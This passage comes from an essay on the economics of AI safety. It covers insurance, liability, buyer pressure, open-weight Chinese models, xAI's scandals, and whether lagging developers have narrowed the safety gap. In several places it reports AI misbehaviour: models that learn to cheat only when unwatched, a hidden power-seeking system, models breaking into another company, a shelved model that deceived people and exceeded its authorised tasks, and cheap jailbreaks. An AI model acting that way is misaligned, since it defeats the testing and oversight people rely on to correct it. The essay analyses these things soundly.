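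Trout replies that even crude prices can help. Insurers can charge by the size of a developer's operations, which makes it more expensive to deploy models widely, even if it doesn't reward careful testing. This could slow the race slightly, but little cover is available, and the premium on it is small for a developer with billions in revenue.

### Who caused it, and when?

Suppose someone uses AI to design a pathogen that kills thousands of people. To make the developer pay, the victims would have to trace the pathogen to its maker, discover which model the maker used, and show that the model gave help the maker couldn't easily have found elsewhere. If each step has a 50% chance of success, the developer pays one time in eight. With q for this chance, its expected loss from lawsuits is

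p × q × min(L, A)

For a $1 trillion loss, halving p would now save Anthropic $62.5 million a year instead of $500 million. This smaller saving is less than the cost of one month of extra testing in the example with a close rival. A developer can also lower q without making anyone safer, by keeping fewer records or hiring better lawyers.

A company's behaviour has less effect on what it pays when the harm appears years later. Workers breathed in asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s, but the largest lawsuits came decades later, when some of the companies no longer existed. Thieves who steal a model might likewise wait years before using it to do serious harm. Trout notes that underwriters may be tempted to sell policies against such delayed harms too cheaply and leave the claims to their successors.

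An insurer also has to reassess the risk with every new model. A developer may replace its best model several times during a one-year policy, and the new one may be able to do dangerous things that the old one couldn't. The insurer could insist on examining each model before release, but a developer in a hurry would be unlikely to agree to give it a veto over launches. Insurers also need to predict what courts will make their customers pay, which is hard because courts have decided almost no cases about AI catastrophes.

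### Nobody can collect on extinction

Insurance against human extinction would never pay out, because nobody would be left to pay or receive a claim. Share prices are hardly better at reflecting this risk. Investors who think AI will bankrupt Anthropic can sell its shares and buy another company's, but those who think AI will kill everyone gain nothing by switching, since every other investment would be worthless too. This may partly explain why Anthropic could raise a record sum while warning of existential risk. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10–25%. He and his colleagues have a strong reason to be careful, because their own lives are at stake, but that reason doesn't come from the market.

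Trout suggests that the government could charge developers a premium for disasters that no private insurer can cover. For extinction, this would amount to a tax on risk, and the government could spend the money on safety. If the premium were pL, the developer in the example would pay $1 billion a year. Halving p would save it $500 million a year, which is the full benefit to society. The cap would no longer matter, because the developer would pay before the disaster, though a developer worth only $20 billion might not be able to afford the premium for long. But this pressure would come from the law, and the government would still have to estimate p. Trout thinks prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, might eventually help. They would work badly for extinction, since nobody could collect the winnings.

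### Nuclear power, terrorism and pandemics

Insurers cover some catastrophes, and their best record is with nuclear power. In the nuclear industry's early days, American utilities were largely unwilling to build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers wouldn't sell it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made operators buy insurance, settled who would be liable and capped liability at $560 million per accident. A pool of private insurers covered the first $60 million, and the government promised to cover the rest.

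The insurers' pool has been profitable. It inspects each reactor and charges more for those it considers riskier, and Trout reports that its ratings correlate with those of the federal regulator and the industry's own safety institute. A 1981 study calculated from premiums that insurers expected one serious accident in every 400 years of running a reactor. A government-commissioned report from 1975 had estimated one in every 20,000 years, and a 1992 review of the accident record found the insurers' figure more accurate. However, the insurers may partly have been reacting to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Premiums also include a margin for uncertainty, so calculating from them overstates how often insurers expect accidents.

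The insurers can evidently distinguish safer reactors from riskier ones. It's less clear how much their surcharges improved safety, because the regulator and the industry's institute were also pressing for improvements. And the insurers never took on the worst risk. Adjusted for inflation, the pool offers about as much cover as it did in 1957. Reactors are also easier to insure than AI models, since they change slowly, stay in one place, and have an operator who is already legally responsible.

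Terrorism shows how insurers behave when they haven't thought about a risk. Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in ordinary business policies at no extra charge, even though earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The September 11 attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Insurers then excluded terrorism or raised prices steeply. The price per dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold.

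Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002, which required insurers to offer terrorism cover and committed the government to sharing very large losses. Insurers began to model attacks and, at least to some extent, to charge riskier industries more. It is doubtful that this made anyone safer, because an attacker who finds one building well protected can choose another.

Insurers had mixed results when COVID-19 arrived. Life insurers had included pandemics in their models, and regulators in some countries required them to hold capital for one, so they coped fairly well. They may also have been lucky, since the disease mostly killed older people, who tend to have less life insurance. Insurers that cover businesses for lost income hadn't foreseen long lockdowns, and some that believed their policies excluded pandemics lost in court. Trout thinks the pandemic was also largely responsible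 for the sharp rise in cyber claims in 2020 and 2021, because criminals exploited public fear and the sudden move to remote work.

Governments paid for much of the economic damage that insurers didn't cover. A life insurer can prepare for a pandemic, but it has no contract with the laboratory or market where one might begin, so its premiums give nobody there a reason to take more care. An AI developer's liability insurer would at least have a contract with a company that could prevent a disaster.

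Trout concludes that insurers price dangers fairly well when they know about them, even if the odds are uncertain, and badly when they have never considered them. Before the year 2000, for example, widely publicised fears that computers would misread the date led insurers to exclude the resulting losses and push customers to fix their software. AI catastrophe is now a known danger too, since developers warn of it. But insurers in all three cases depended on low coverage limits, exclusions or government help for the largest losses, so their record is much better evidence that they could price a $500 million AI accident than a $1 trillion one.

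### Can insuring smaller disasters prevent larger ones?

Trout argues that insurers can make human extinction less likely without covering it. If the same failures could cause both a $10 billion disaster and extinction, a developer that takes precautions against the disaster also reduces the chance of extinction.

This works only if the same precaution helps against both disasters and preventing the smaller one justifies its cost. Suppose a developer worth more than $20 billion could spend $60 million a year to isolate its models better during testing, which would cut the annual chance that an escaped model does $20 billion of damage through hacking from 1% to 0.5%. If courts would make the developer pay for that damage, the isolation would save an expected $100 million a year, so the developer should buy it. The public would also get some protection against a much worse escape at no extra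 cost. If the isolation cost $170 million a year, the developer would refuse.

The argument seems right for escapes of this kind. It also seems right for the theft of models, because the same controls keep out thieves whether they want to commit fraud or build weapons. It fails where the smaller accidents and the catastrophes have different causes. For example, an insurer that pays for deleted databases will want coding agents to ask permission before they delete anything, but that won't stop a chatbot from helping someone make a pathogen.

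Basing premiums on small accidents could backfire if a developer reduces those accidents by hiding their cause. For example, a developer might train a model until testers no longer catch it cheating. Claims would fall and the insurer would lower the premium, but the model may only have learned to cheat when nobody is checking. The power-seeking system that Karnofsky describes would cause no small accidents while it waited, so its developer would qualify for the lowest premium.

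## Can lagging developers avoid buyers and staff who care about safety?

Even if outsiders could measure safety perfectly, a developer with a poor score could look for buyers, workers or investors who don't mind it. Market segmentation, the division of these people into groups that want different things, makes this possible as long as the groups that don't ask for safety bring in enough money.

### How many careful buyers does it take?

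Suppose a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue is considering a safety practice that would cost $1 billion a year, including the cost of any delay. Buyers who care about the practice would withdraw 30% of their spending if the developer didn't adopt it.

If these buyers account for 20% of revenue, they spend $2 billion, and the developer loses $600 million by refusing. The practice costs more than that, so the developer refuses. If they account for 50%, it loses $1.5 billion and adopts the practice. It adopts when

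careful buyers' share of revenue × fraction they would withdraw × revenue > cost

With these figures, the share has to exceed 1 / (0.3 × 10), or one third.

This formula compares the cost with lost revenue. A developer with fewer customers also spends less on serving them, so it loses less profit than revenue, and the true threshold is higher. Rolfes estimated that Anthropic would keep about 44% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 after paying for computing. At that margin, careful buyers would have to supply 76% of revenue.

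Revenue growth, by contrast, lowers the threshold. If the practice still costs $1 billion when revenue reaches $30 billion, the threshold falls by two thirds. A small developer can ignore careful buyers more easily than a large one, at least for practices whose cost doesn't grow with sales.

Refusing once also makes it easier for a developer to refuse again. In the first case, careful buyers cut their spending from $2 billion to $1.4 billion and now supply only 15% of revenue. If they threatened to cut their remaining spending by 30% over a second practice, the developer would risk losing $420 million, compared with the $600 million it lost the first time.

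A lagging developer can protect itself in several ways:

- **Low prices.** Buyers who want the cheapest model that works will rarely pay extra for safety.
- **Fewer restrictions.** Some buyers want the very things that safeguards prevent. If the practice drove away $300 million of their spending, the threshold in the first calculation would rise from 33% to 43%.
- **A founder's money.** A rich founder can keep funding a developer that other investors distrust.
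- **A parent company's income.** Profits from another business can cover the developer's losses.
- **State support.** A government may value a domestic AI industry more than its profits.
- **Foreign markets.** A developer that loses careful buyers in one country can sell in another.

xAI has relied mainly on its founder, its parent company and looser restrictions. Chinese developers have relied more on low prices, state support and the size of the world market.

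### xAI after its scandals

In July 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". The next day xAI released a new model, Grok 4, without publishing any safety tests, which Samuel Marks of Anthropic called reckless. Within a week of the posts, the Pentagon had chosen xAI, along with Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, to develop AI for national security work (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*).

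Around the end of 2025, users got Grok to make sexualised pictures of real people, including children. In January, while the pictures were spreading, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, $5 billion more than its target. SpaceX absorbed xAI in February and went public in June. Consumers didn't abandon Grok after the Hitler posts either, since its share of the chatbot app market grew more than ninefold between January 2025 and January 2026.

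SpaceX set aside more than $500 million for possible losses in court, partly because of Grok's sexualised images (Zeff and Dave, 2026, *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*). That is less than 1% of the $75 billion it raised from the public a few weeks later. Gizmodo reports that SpaceX warned investors about Grok's "Spicy" mode, which makes explicit images and videos, and its combative "Unhinged" voice mode. SpaceX presumably thought these features were worth the risk, since it could have removed them before selling shares.

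Business customers may have punished xAI more than consumers did. SpaceX admits in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it has few customers for its AI products compared with some competitors. Rolfes put xAI's revenue at $3.2 billion a year in June, against $47 billion for Anthropic. But xAI started later and was weaker in coding, the most lucrative business market, so it's hard to say how much of the gap came from distrust.

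xAI could afford to have few customers. In 2025 SpaceX's AI business, which includes X, had an operating loss of $6.4 billion. Its internet business, mostly the Starlink satellite service, made a profit of $4.4 billion, enough to cover about 70% of that loss. In the first quarter of 2026 the internet profit covered less than half of the AI loss, and investors and lenders had to supply the rest. Musk was to hold about 82% of the votes after the share sale, so investors and lenders couldn't make him spend less on AI or more on safety.

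By the third quarter, xAI's owner, SpaceX, had a better source of money. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reports that its AI business took in $7.56 billion that quarter, partly by leasing computing power to Anthropic and Google. If Anthropic paid its full $1.25 billion a month, it supplied about half of that revenue. Together, the AI and rocket businesses lost $3.1 billion in the first quarter but made an operating profit of about $420 million in the third.

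Anthropic, the developer with the best reputation for safety, is therefore helping to fund xAI, which has one of the worst. In principle, Anthropic has power that careful buyers often lack, because it supplies so much of the revenue. It could offer to keep renting only if xAI improved its testing. But that would risk Anthropic's own supply of computing power, which it can't replace quickly.

Outsiders can also put pressure on a developer by threatening its parent company's other businesses. In August 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court froze the Brazilian assets of SpaceX's Starlink over alleged violations by X, although SpaceX didn't own X at the time. US federal agencies supplied about a fifth of SpaceX's revenue in 2025, or $3.7 billion. If they threatened to withdraw 30% of that over a safety practice at xAI, SpaceX could lose $1.1 billion. However, the agencies need SpaceX's rockets and satellites,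 and the Pentagon has been asking AI developers for fewer limits.

In *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, Deutscher (2026) reported a safer Grok in September 2026. By then SpaceX was trying to win business customers, but it was also facing investigations and lawsuits, so the improvement can't be attributed to careful buyers alone.

### Chinese models in American companies

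Several Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a report on how American companies use them. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives details of the three companies they studied:

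- Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen for an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another version summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
- Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its main model, Composer 2, on one from Moonshot AI. The public found out only after an independent developer identified the original.
- DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it spent at least $5,000 each in running costs. Replacing one of them could take six months, though it could replace most of the others almost immediately.

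Over one year, Chinese models also made up 41% of downloads from the leading online library of open models. Downloads are a crude measure, since a hobbyist's experiment counts as much as Airbnb's assistant, but these models are clearly popular.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that companies choose Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough. Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* quotes Airbnb's chief executive calling Qwen "fast and cheap". American developers offer little competition in open-weight models. In the latest independent ranking that the House committees reviewed, the best American one came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

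Airbnb runs Qwen on servers in the United States, which the committees accept greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb dealt with the danger to its customers itself, so it had no reason to ask Alibaba to change anything. This is a partial exception to what Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told Smalley, that companies will always "ignore security and safety issues" to reduce their initial costs.

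State support helps keep the prices low. The House Homeland Security Committee says that leading Chinese developers make heavy losses and that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing keep them going. The two chairs want Congress to restrict these models, so they have a reason to emphasise Beijing's role. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, has the opposite interest. In its article *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), Chinese experts call the inquiry political and warn that it would raise American companies' costs. They are probably right about the costs, because buyers chose these models largely to save money.

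The evidence on these developers' safety practices is mixed. DeepSeek failed the Future of Life Institute's index. In September 2025 the US standards agency NIST reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. That report is more than a year old, and newer models may do better.

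Zhipu's latest model originally refused about 95% of harmful requests in one assessment, so the company had evidently worked on its safeguards. But testers reduced the refusal rate to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. NIST considers the model the most capable open-weight model yet at cyberattacks. A competing American developer reported that Zhipu's model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged five months earlier to be too dangerous for general release.

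### Why a downloaded model escapes its maker's reputation

Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid nothing to any Chinese developer. If both stopped using Chinese models, the developers would lose no revenue, so even a complete boycott by such buyers has a value of zero in the formula.

Users also may not know who developed the model they are using. A company can download a model, adapt it and sell it under another name, as Anysphere did when it built Composer 2 from a Moonshot AI model. If a criminal uses such a product to break into a bank, the bank's customers may blame the criminal, the bank or the product's seller long before they consider the original developer.

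The developer loses control of the model too. Anthropic could ban the extortionist who misused Claude Code because the model ran on computers that Anthropic controlled or could refuse to supply. Zhipu can't ban users of a copy running in somebody else's data centre, or withdraw that copy after discovering a flaw. It can release a safer version, but criminals will keep using the old one.

Insurers have little leverage over these developers either. An insurer can inspect Airbnb, charge it more or exclude its chatbot from cover, but it has no contract with Alibaba through which to demand better testing. Open-weight licences commonly disclaim responsibility for what users do, and an American victim might struggle to collect a judgment against a Chinese developer. The developer therefore has little reason to buy liability insurance in the United States, and higher premiums can't influence it if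 it doesn't buy any.

The companies that run these models have no more reason to look for dangers to strangers than the hospital in the earlier example does. Airbnb would gain nothing commercially by checking whether Qwen could help someone attack a power grid.

Supporters of open models argue that openness improves safety in other ways. In a July 2026 letter organised by Microsoft, 235 companies argued that outside researchers can examine open models and develop safeguards for them, while closed models can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Outside scrutiny is a real advantage, especially for finding faults that the developer missed. It helps less against users who deliberately remove the safeguards, a problem that affects American open-weight models just as much.

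Chinese developers may become less insulated from their users. The committees report that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Once a company such as Airbnb has to pay for a model, it can threaten to leave. It would probably make demands about price and data, but a developer that depends on large corporate customers at least has to listen to what they want.

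### Doing without careful researchers

Lagging developers also need staff. SpaceX, which owns xAI, told investors that a tight labour market had hurt its recruitment, particularly for AI, and that continued turnover might damage morale. It didn't mention safety as a reason, and other developers also complain about the shortage of good engineers.

A developer with enough money can buy a whole company instead of persuading researchers one at a time. SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion, according to a CNBC report quoted by Slashdot. Cursor's engineers could still refuse to work for SpaceX, but they would have to find new jobs, which is harder than ignoring a recruiter.

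Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, reduces the need to hire. A researcher can turn down a job at a lagging developer and still help it, because the developer can copy part of what the researcher built elsewhere. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA concluded that six leading Chinese developers had distilled American frontier models on an industrial scale. The committees say that the developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect the answers. The companies that signed Microsoft's letter defend distillation as a common and legitimate technique, but distinguish it from misappropriation.

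Lagging developers may also hire people who care about safety and then ignore their warnings. On 1 December 2026 New Mexico sued Musk, xAI, X and SpaceX over sexual images that Grok allegedly made of real children in the state. The state alleges that the defendants ignored warnings from staff, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). No court has ruled on this, but if it's true, xAI went ahead despite having employees who cared about safety.

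### When one standard is cheaper than two

A developer can sell a stricter version of its product to careful buyers and a looser version to careless ones. But each version requires its own tests, updates and support staff, so it may be cheaper to give everyone the strict one. The legal scholar Anu Bradford described this incentive to adopt a single standard in her work on European regulation, and large private buyers can create it too.

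If the developer has already decided to serve the careful buyers, a single strict standard costs less when

cost of keeping a second version > cost of running the safeguards for everyone else + profit lost from buyers who dislike them

Suppose a developer spends $200 million a year to offer a second, less strict version. Selling only the strict version would avoid that expense, but the developer would spend $100 million running the safeguards for the remaining customers and lose $50 million in profit because some of them would leave. It would still save $50 million overall. If many customers wanted explicit images and the developer would lose $300 million in profit when they left, it would keep both versions.

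Grok shows how easily a developer can keep two versions of a model. In May 2025 Microsoft began offering Grok 3 to business customers through its cloud service, with tighter controls than the version that remained available on X.

Customer pressure has a serious weakness when the danger is to third parties, because a developer can limit its safeguards to the buyers who demand them. A bank that buys a well-guarded model is still exposed if criminals can attack it with a looser version from the same developer. Careful buyers therefore need to ask for practices that the developer can't easily reserve for them, or make their purchases conditional on how it treats all its customers.

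| Safety practice | Can the developer limit it to buyers who ask? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | Yes, with different settings for each product | Two versions |
| Leaving dangerous material out of training | Only by training a second model | One standard |
| Protecting model weights from theft | No, if all customers use the same model | One standard |
| Longer testing before launch | Partly, by selling to less careful buyers first | Depends on the value of an early start |

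Even when a practice has to cover everyone, a developer can decide not to adopt it. For example, hospitals and banks can get a developer to protect its model weights better only if the profit it could lose on their business is more than the extra protection would cost.

A single company can put enough pressure on a developer to change its behavior if it stands between the developer and most of its customers. In December 2020 Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on Pornhub after reports that it hosted videos of child abuse and rape. Within days the site removed all videos from unverified users, which were most of its collection. The victims weren't customers, so they couldn't withhold purchases, but the card companies could cut off much of the site's income. Apple and Google have similar power over chatbots through their app stores. Three US senators asked them to remove X and Grok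 in January 2026, but both apps stayed available.

Cloud companies could likewise refuse to host a model until its developer published certain tests. A developer that sells access through their services would find this hard to ignore. It would matter much less to a developer that gives its model away, because customers could move their copies to another server without reducing the developer's income.

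## What has made lagging developers change

Some lagging developers have adopted safety practices even though rich owners, low prices or undemanding buyers protect them from market pressure. Their reasons are hard to identify because markets, laws, accidents and the convictions of the people in charge often push the same way at the same time. But each cause should produce a different pattern. Changes caused by markets should follow the loss of customers, staff or investors, or a rival's success with the same practice. Changes caused by law should cluster before deadlines and go about as far as the law requires. Accidents should lead to changes within weeks, mostly at the companies that had them. A developer acting on conviction should sometimes adopt a practice before others do, at its own expense and without being forced to.

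### Safety frameworks and their deadlines

In a safety framework, a developer names the dangerous abilities its models might acquire and says how it will test for them and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind on 17 May 2024. Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They included Meta, xAI, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai).

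Meta published its framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit. Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs the same month. Meta was 17 months behind Anthropic but on time for Paris, which suggests it was responding to the deadline more than to a competitor. Governments had set the date and would notice who missed it, even though the Seoul promise wasn't legally binding.

But they did nothing to developers who missed it. xAI's document was a draft that covered only unspecified future models. xAI said it would finish a revised version within three months, but it did not. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Zhipu and Mistral to publish full frameworks.

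xAI finally published a finished framework on 20 August 2025. In the previous six weeks, xAI had gone through the scandal over Grok's praise of Hitler, and the European Union's AI Act had begun to impose duties on developers of the most capable models. The EU's code of practice gives developers a way to show that they comply with the Act, and its safety chapter calls for a framework. xAI signed that chapter and rejected the rest of the code. Embarrassment may have hurried xAI along, but it had ignored its own deadline in May, and the new legal duty is the better explanation for what changed by August. (Meta refused to sign any of the code, citing legal uncertainty, but the Act still applies to it.)

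California's SB 53 has required the largest frontier developers to publish a framework, and to follow it, since January 2026. The Future of Life Institute observes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. The law's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. A developer that cared only about profit would publish the document, which costs very little, but would rather pay a fine than spend $170 million on the month of testing in the earlier example.

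xAI seems to have changed mainly its documents. The institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team, and no procedure connecting a crossed danger threshold to a decision about whether to release a model. xAI changed its product when governments acted directly. In January 2026, after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and British and Californian authorities had opened investigations, X restricted how Grok could edit pictures of real people. It blocked some requests only in places where the resulting pictures would be illegal.

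Meta's practice changed more. It began paying outsiders for finding flaws related to catastrophic risk. Unlike xAI, it also joined Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. No law required this, and the pilot preceded that summer's break-ins. Meta's three strongest American rivals were taking part, so staying out would have been conspicuous. This is probably the best example of a lagging developer voluntarily matching its competitors on a demanding practice.

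### Did OpenAI copy Anthropic's outside evaluators?

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published (METR, 2026). When Anthropic promised outside evaluators employee-like access on 12 September, Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). OpenAI can't have lost any customers or researchers over the matter within hours, but Altman could easily see how it would look if only Anthropic made the promise, and a race to the top is supposed to work through this kind of pressure.

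The two companies then kept their promises differently. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team had company equipment and office space. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models work covertly against their developers' control.
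- METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce has six weeks to judge whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo can publish what it learns in conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for this kind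 of evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. OpenAI matched Anthropic's words in a day, and two months later introduced a narrower practice that still goes well beyond what it allowed in June.

The Hugging Face break-in gave OpenAI its own reason to open up, so copying isn't the only explanation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who see only the finished model could never have caught the problem. OpenAI and Anthropic, like Meta and xAI, had also promised audits by signing the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration was considering giving it legal force. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented its programme as fulfilling the accord and didn't mention Altman's earlier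 pledge, while Anthropic cited both the accord and its own commitment.

Even Anthropic's version may be a weak check. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not one, because METR is small, some of its staff have close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke its access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. But METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and NPR reports that those conclusions worried people in the field and led to calls for new regulation. Anthropic would probably not have allowed METR to publish them if it only wanted good publicity.

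### The pauses of summer 2026

Axios reports that Altman said the Hugging Face break-in forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Anthropic's models had also taken unauthorised actions during tests of their hacking ability. Both companies took steps to pause training while they investigated, according to Nolan, though no law required them to.

Nolan says that they acted partly in response to the "Pacing the Frontier" letter from employees. That is possible, but Altman was already describing OpenAI's pause around the time the letter appeared, so the break-in was probably the main reason. The break-in also made continued training a greater commercial risk. A developer that keeps training after its models have attacked another company risks a second attack, which a court would find much harder to excuse.

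OpenAI's pause was short. On 28 August, 38 days after it disclosed the break-in, it began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. The pause gave OpenAI time to find out what had gone wrong but did little to slow the race.

### Models held back

The US government caused one of the year's delays. At its request, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" so that officials could assess it before the public launch on 9 July, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

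OpenAI decided to shelve its next major model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on 28 September that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and cited the Wall Street Journal's account that it deceived people more and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. Shelving a model is one of the most expensive safety practices, but OpenAI also had a commercial reason to do it, because customers dislike an agent that lies and exceeds its instructions. The company had also recently seen what an uncontrolled model could do. The case supports the idea that markets reward safety where it overlaps with reliability, but it doesn't show that OpenAI would hold back a model that customers liked and that endangered only third parties.

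Anthropic has delayed training its next model and asked for mandatory checks on AI, according to *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026). Delaying training is harder to explain commercially than delaying a release, because customers have no model to compare with others. Amodei had been calling for a slowdown since September, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for legislation alongside Anthropic's voluntary steps. These actions look like conviction, but they also fit a company trying to persuade governments to slow its rivals too, so that its own restraint would put it at much less of a disadvantage.

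### Has the gap narrowed?

If leaders pull lagging developers along, the gap between them should shrink. The AI Safety Index has appeared four times, enough for a rough check. For the summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected public documents and surveyed companies. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in six areas, using absolute standards. The institute converted the grades to a scale from 0 for an F to 4 for an A, averaged them within each area, and averaged the area scores.

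| Developer | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Zhipu | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Average of the top three minus average of the other three | 0.83 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.37 |

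The gap between the lagging developers and the leaders has widened. Meta doubled its score, but the leaders improved by as much, so it remains about one grade behind their average. xAI scored lower in 2026 than in the first edition. The leaders stopped improving after the winter, when reviewers were marking them down for weakening their promises to pause. The gap therefore grew this year only because xAI and Zhipu got worse.

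These scores are noisy. Zhipu's fell by almost half, recovered and fell again within two years, and its safety practices can hardly have changed that much. The index also depends on what companies choose to publish, and the institute admits that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. It can't assess how well a company protects its model weights. Companies earn part of their grade by filling in the institute's own survey, which xAI failed to do for the first time in 2026, and by endorsing a statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. In the 2026 edition, reviewers also began considering military use and the handling of serious incidents. The institute stopped collecting evidence for that edition on 3 June, so it doesn't cover the break-ins, the pauses or the outside evaluators.

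Tests of the models themselves give a somewhat different ranking. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models held up against FAR.AI's attacks, while those of xAI's and Google's broke easily. Google is third on the index, so good documents don't guarantee good safeguards. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that some developers already use, so the weaker developers can't say that nobody knows how to do better. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) also reports large differences in how models behave as agents, with open-weight models doing worst. Neither project has run long enough to show a trend.

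### A warning from the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. At the end of the decade the American industry's trade association started Responsible Care, a set of more than 100 management practices in areas such as pollution, plant safety and transport. The association required every member to sign up but had no effective way to punish those that didn't follow the practices.

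In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether Responsible Care worked. They followed about 3,600 plants from 1987 to 1996 using the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which plants must report their emissions. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity. Because a large pesticide factory will release more than a small paint factory however careful it is, they compared each plant's emissions with those expected that year from a plant of its size in the same line of business. They then looked at whether members' plants improved faster than the others.

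Members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, didn't improve their environmental performance faster than non-members, and by some of King and Lenox's estimates they improved more slowly. Companies with dirtier records for their line of business were also more likely to be members.

A programme without sanctions attracts dirty companies. Suppose the programme's good name is worth $5 million a year to any member, and following its practices would cost a clean company $1 million and a dirty one $20 million. If the association expels companies that cheat, only the clean one joins. If it doesn't, the dirty company can join, spend nothing on the practices and still gain the $5 million. It may gain even more than the clean one, since it has more to hide. As outsiders learn that some members are dirty, the name loses value, and eventually the clean company has little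 reason to pay for the practices either.

The study relied on companies' own reports of their emissions, and comparing members with non-members can't show whether the programme encouraged non-members to improve as well. But Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, using a different method and data up to 2001, later found that membership raised plants' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

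The Seoul commitments had the same weakness, since xAI could sign them, publish a draft that covered none of its existing models and suffer no penalty. The White House accord will share this weakness unless the government enforces the accord or auditors can publish their findings. Frontier developers are well known and there are only a few of them, so journalists can watch them more closely than anyone watched hundreds of chemical companies. That makes empty promises easier to expose, but someone still has to penalize the companies that make them.

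### Markets, law, accidents and conviction

| Change | What came just before | Did a law require it? | What changed | Likeliest main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's framework, February 2025 | The Seoul deadline | No | Mainly a document | Official deadline |
| xAI's framework, August 2025 | A scandal and new EU duties | Yes, in the EU | Mainly a document | Law |
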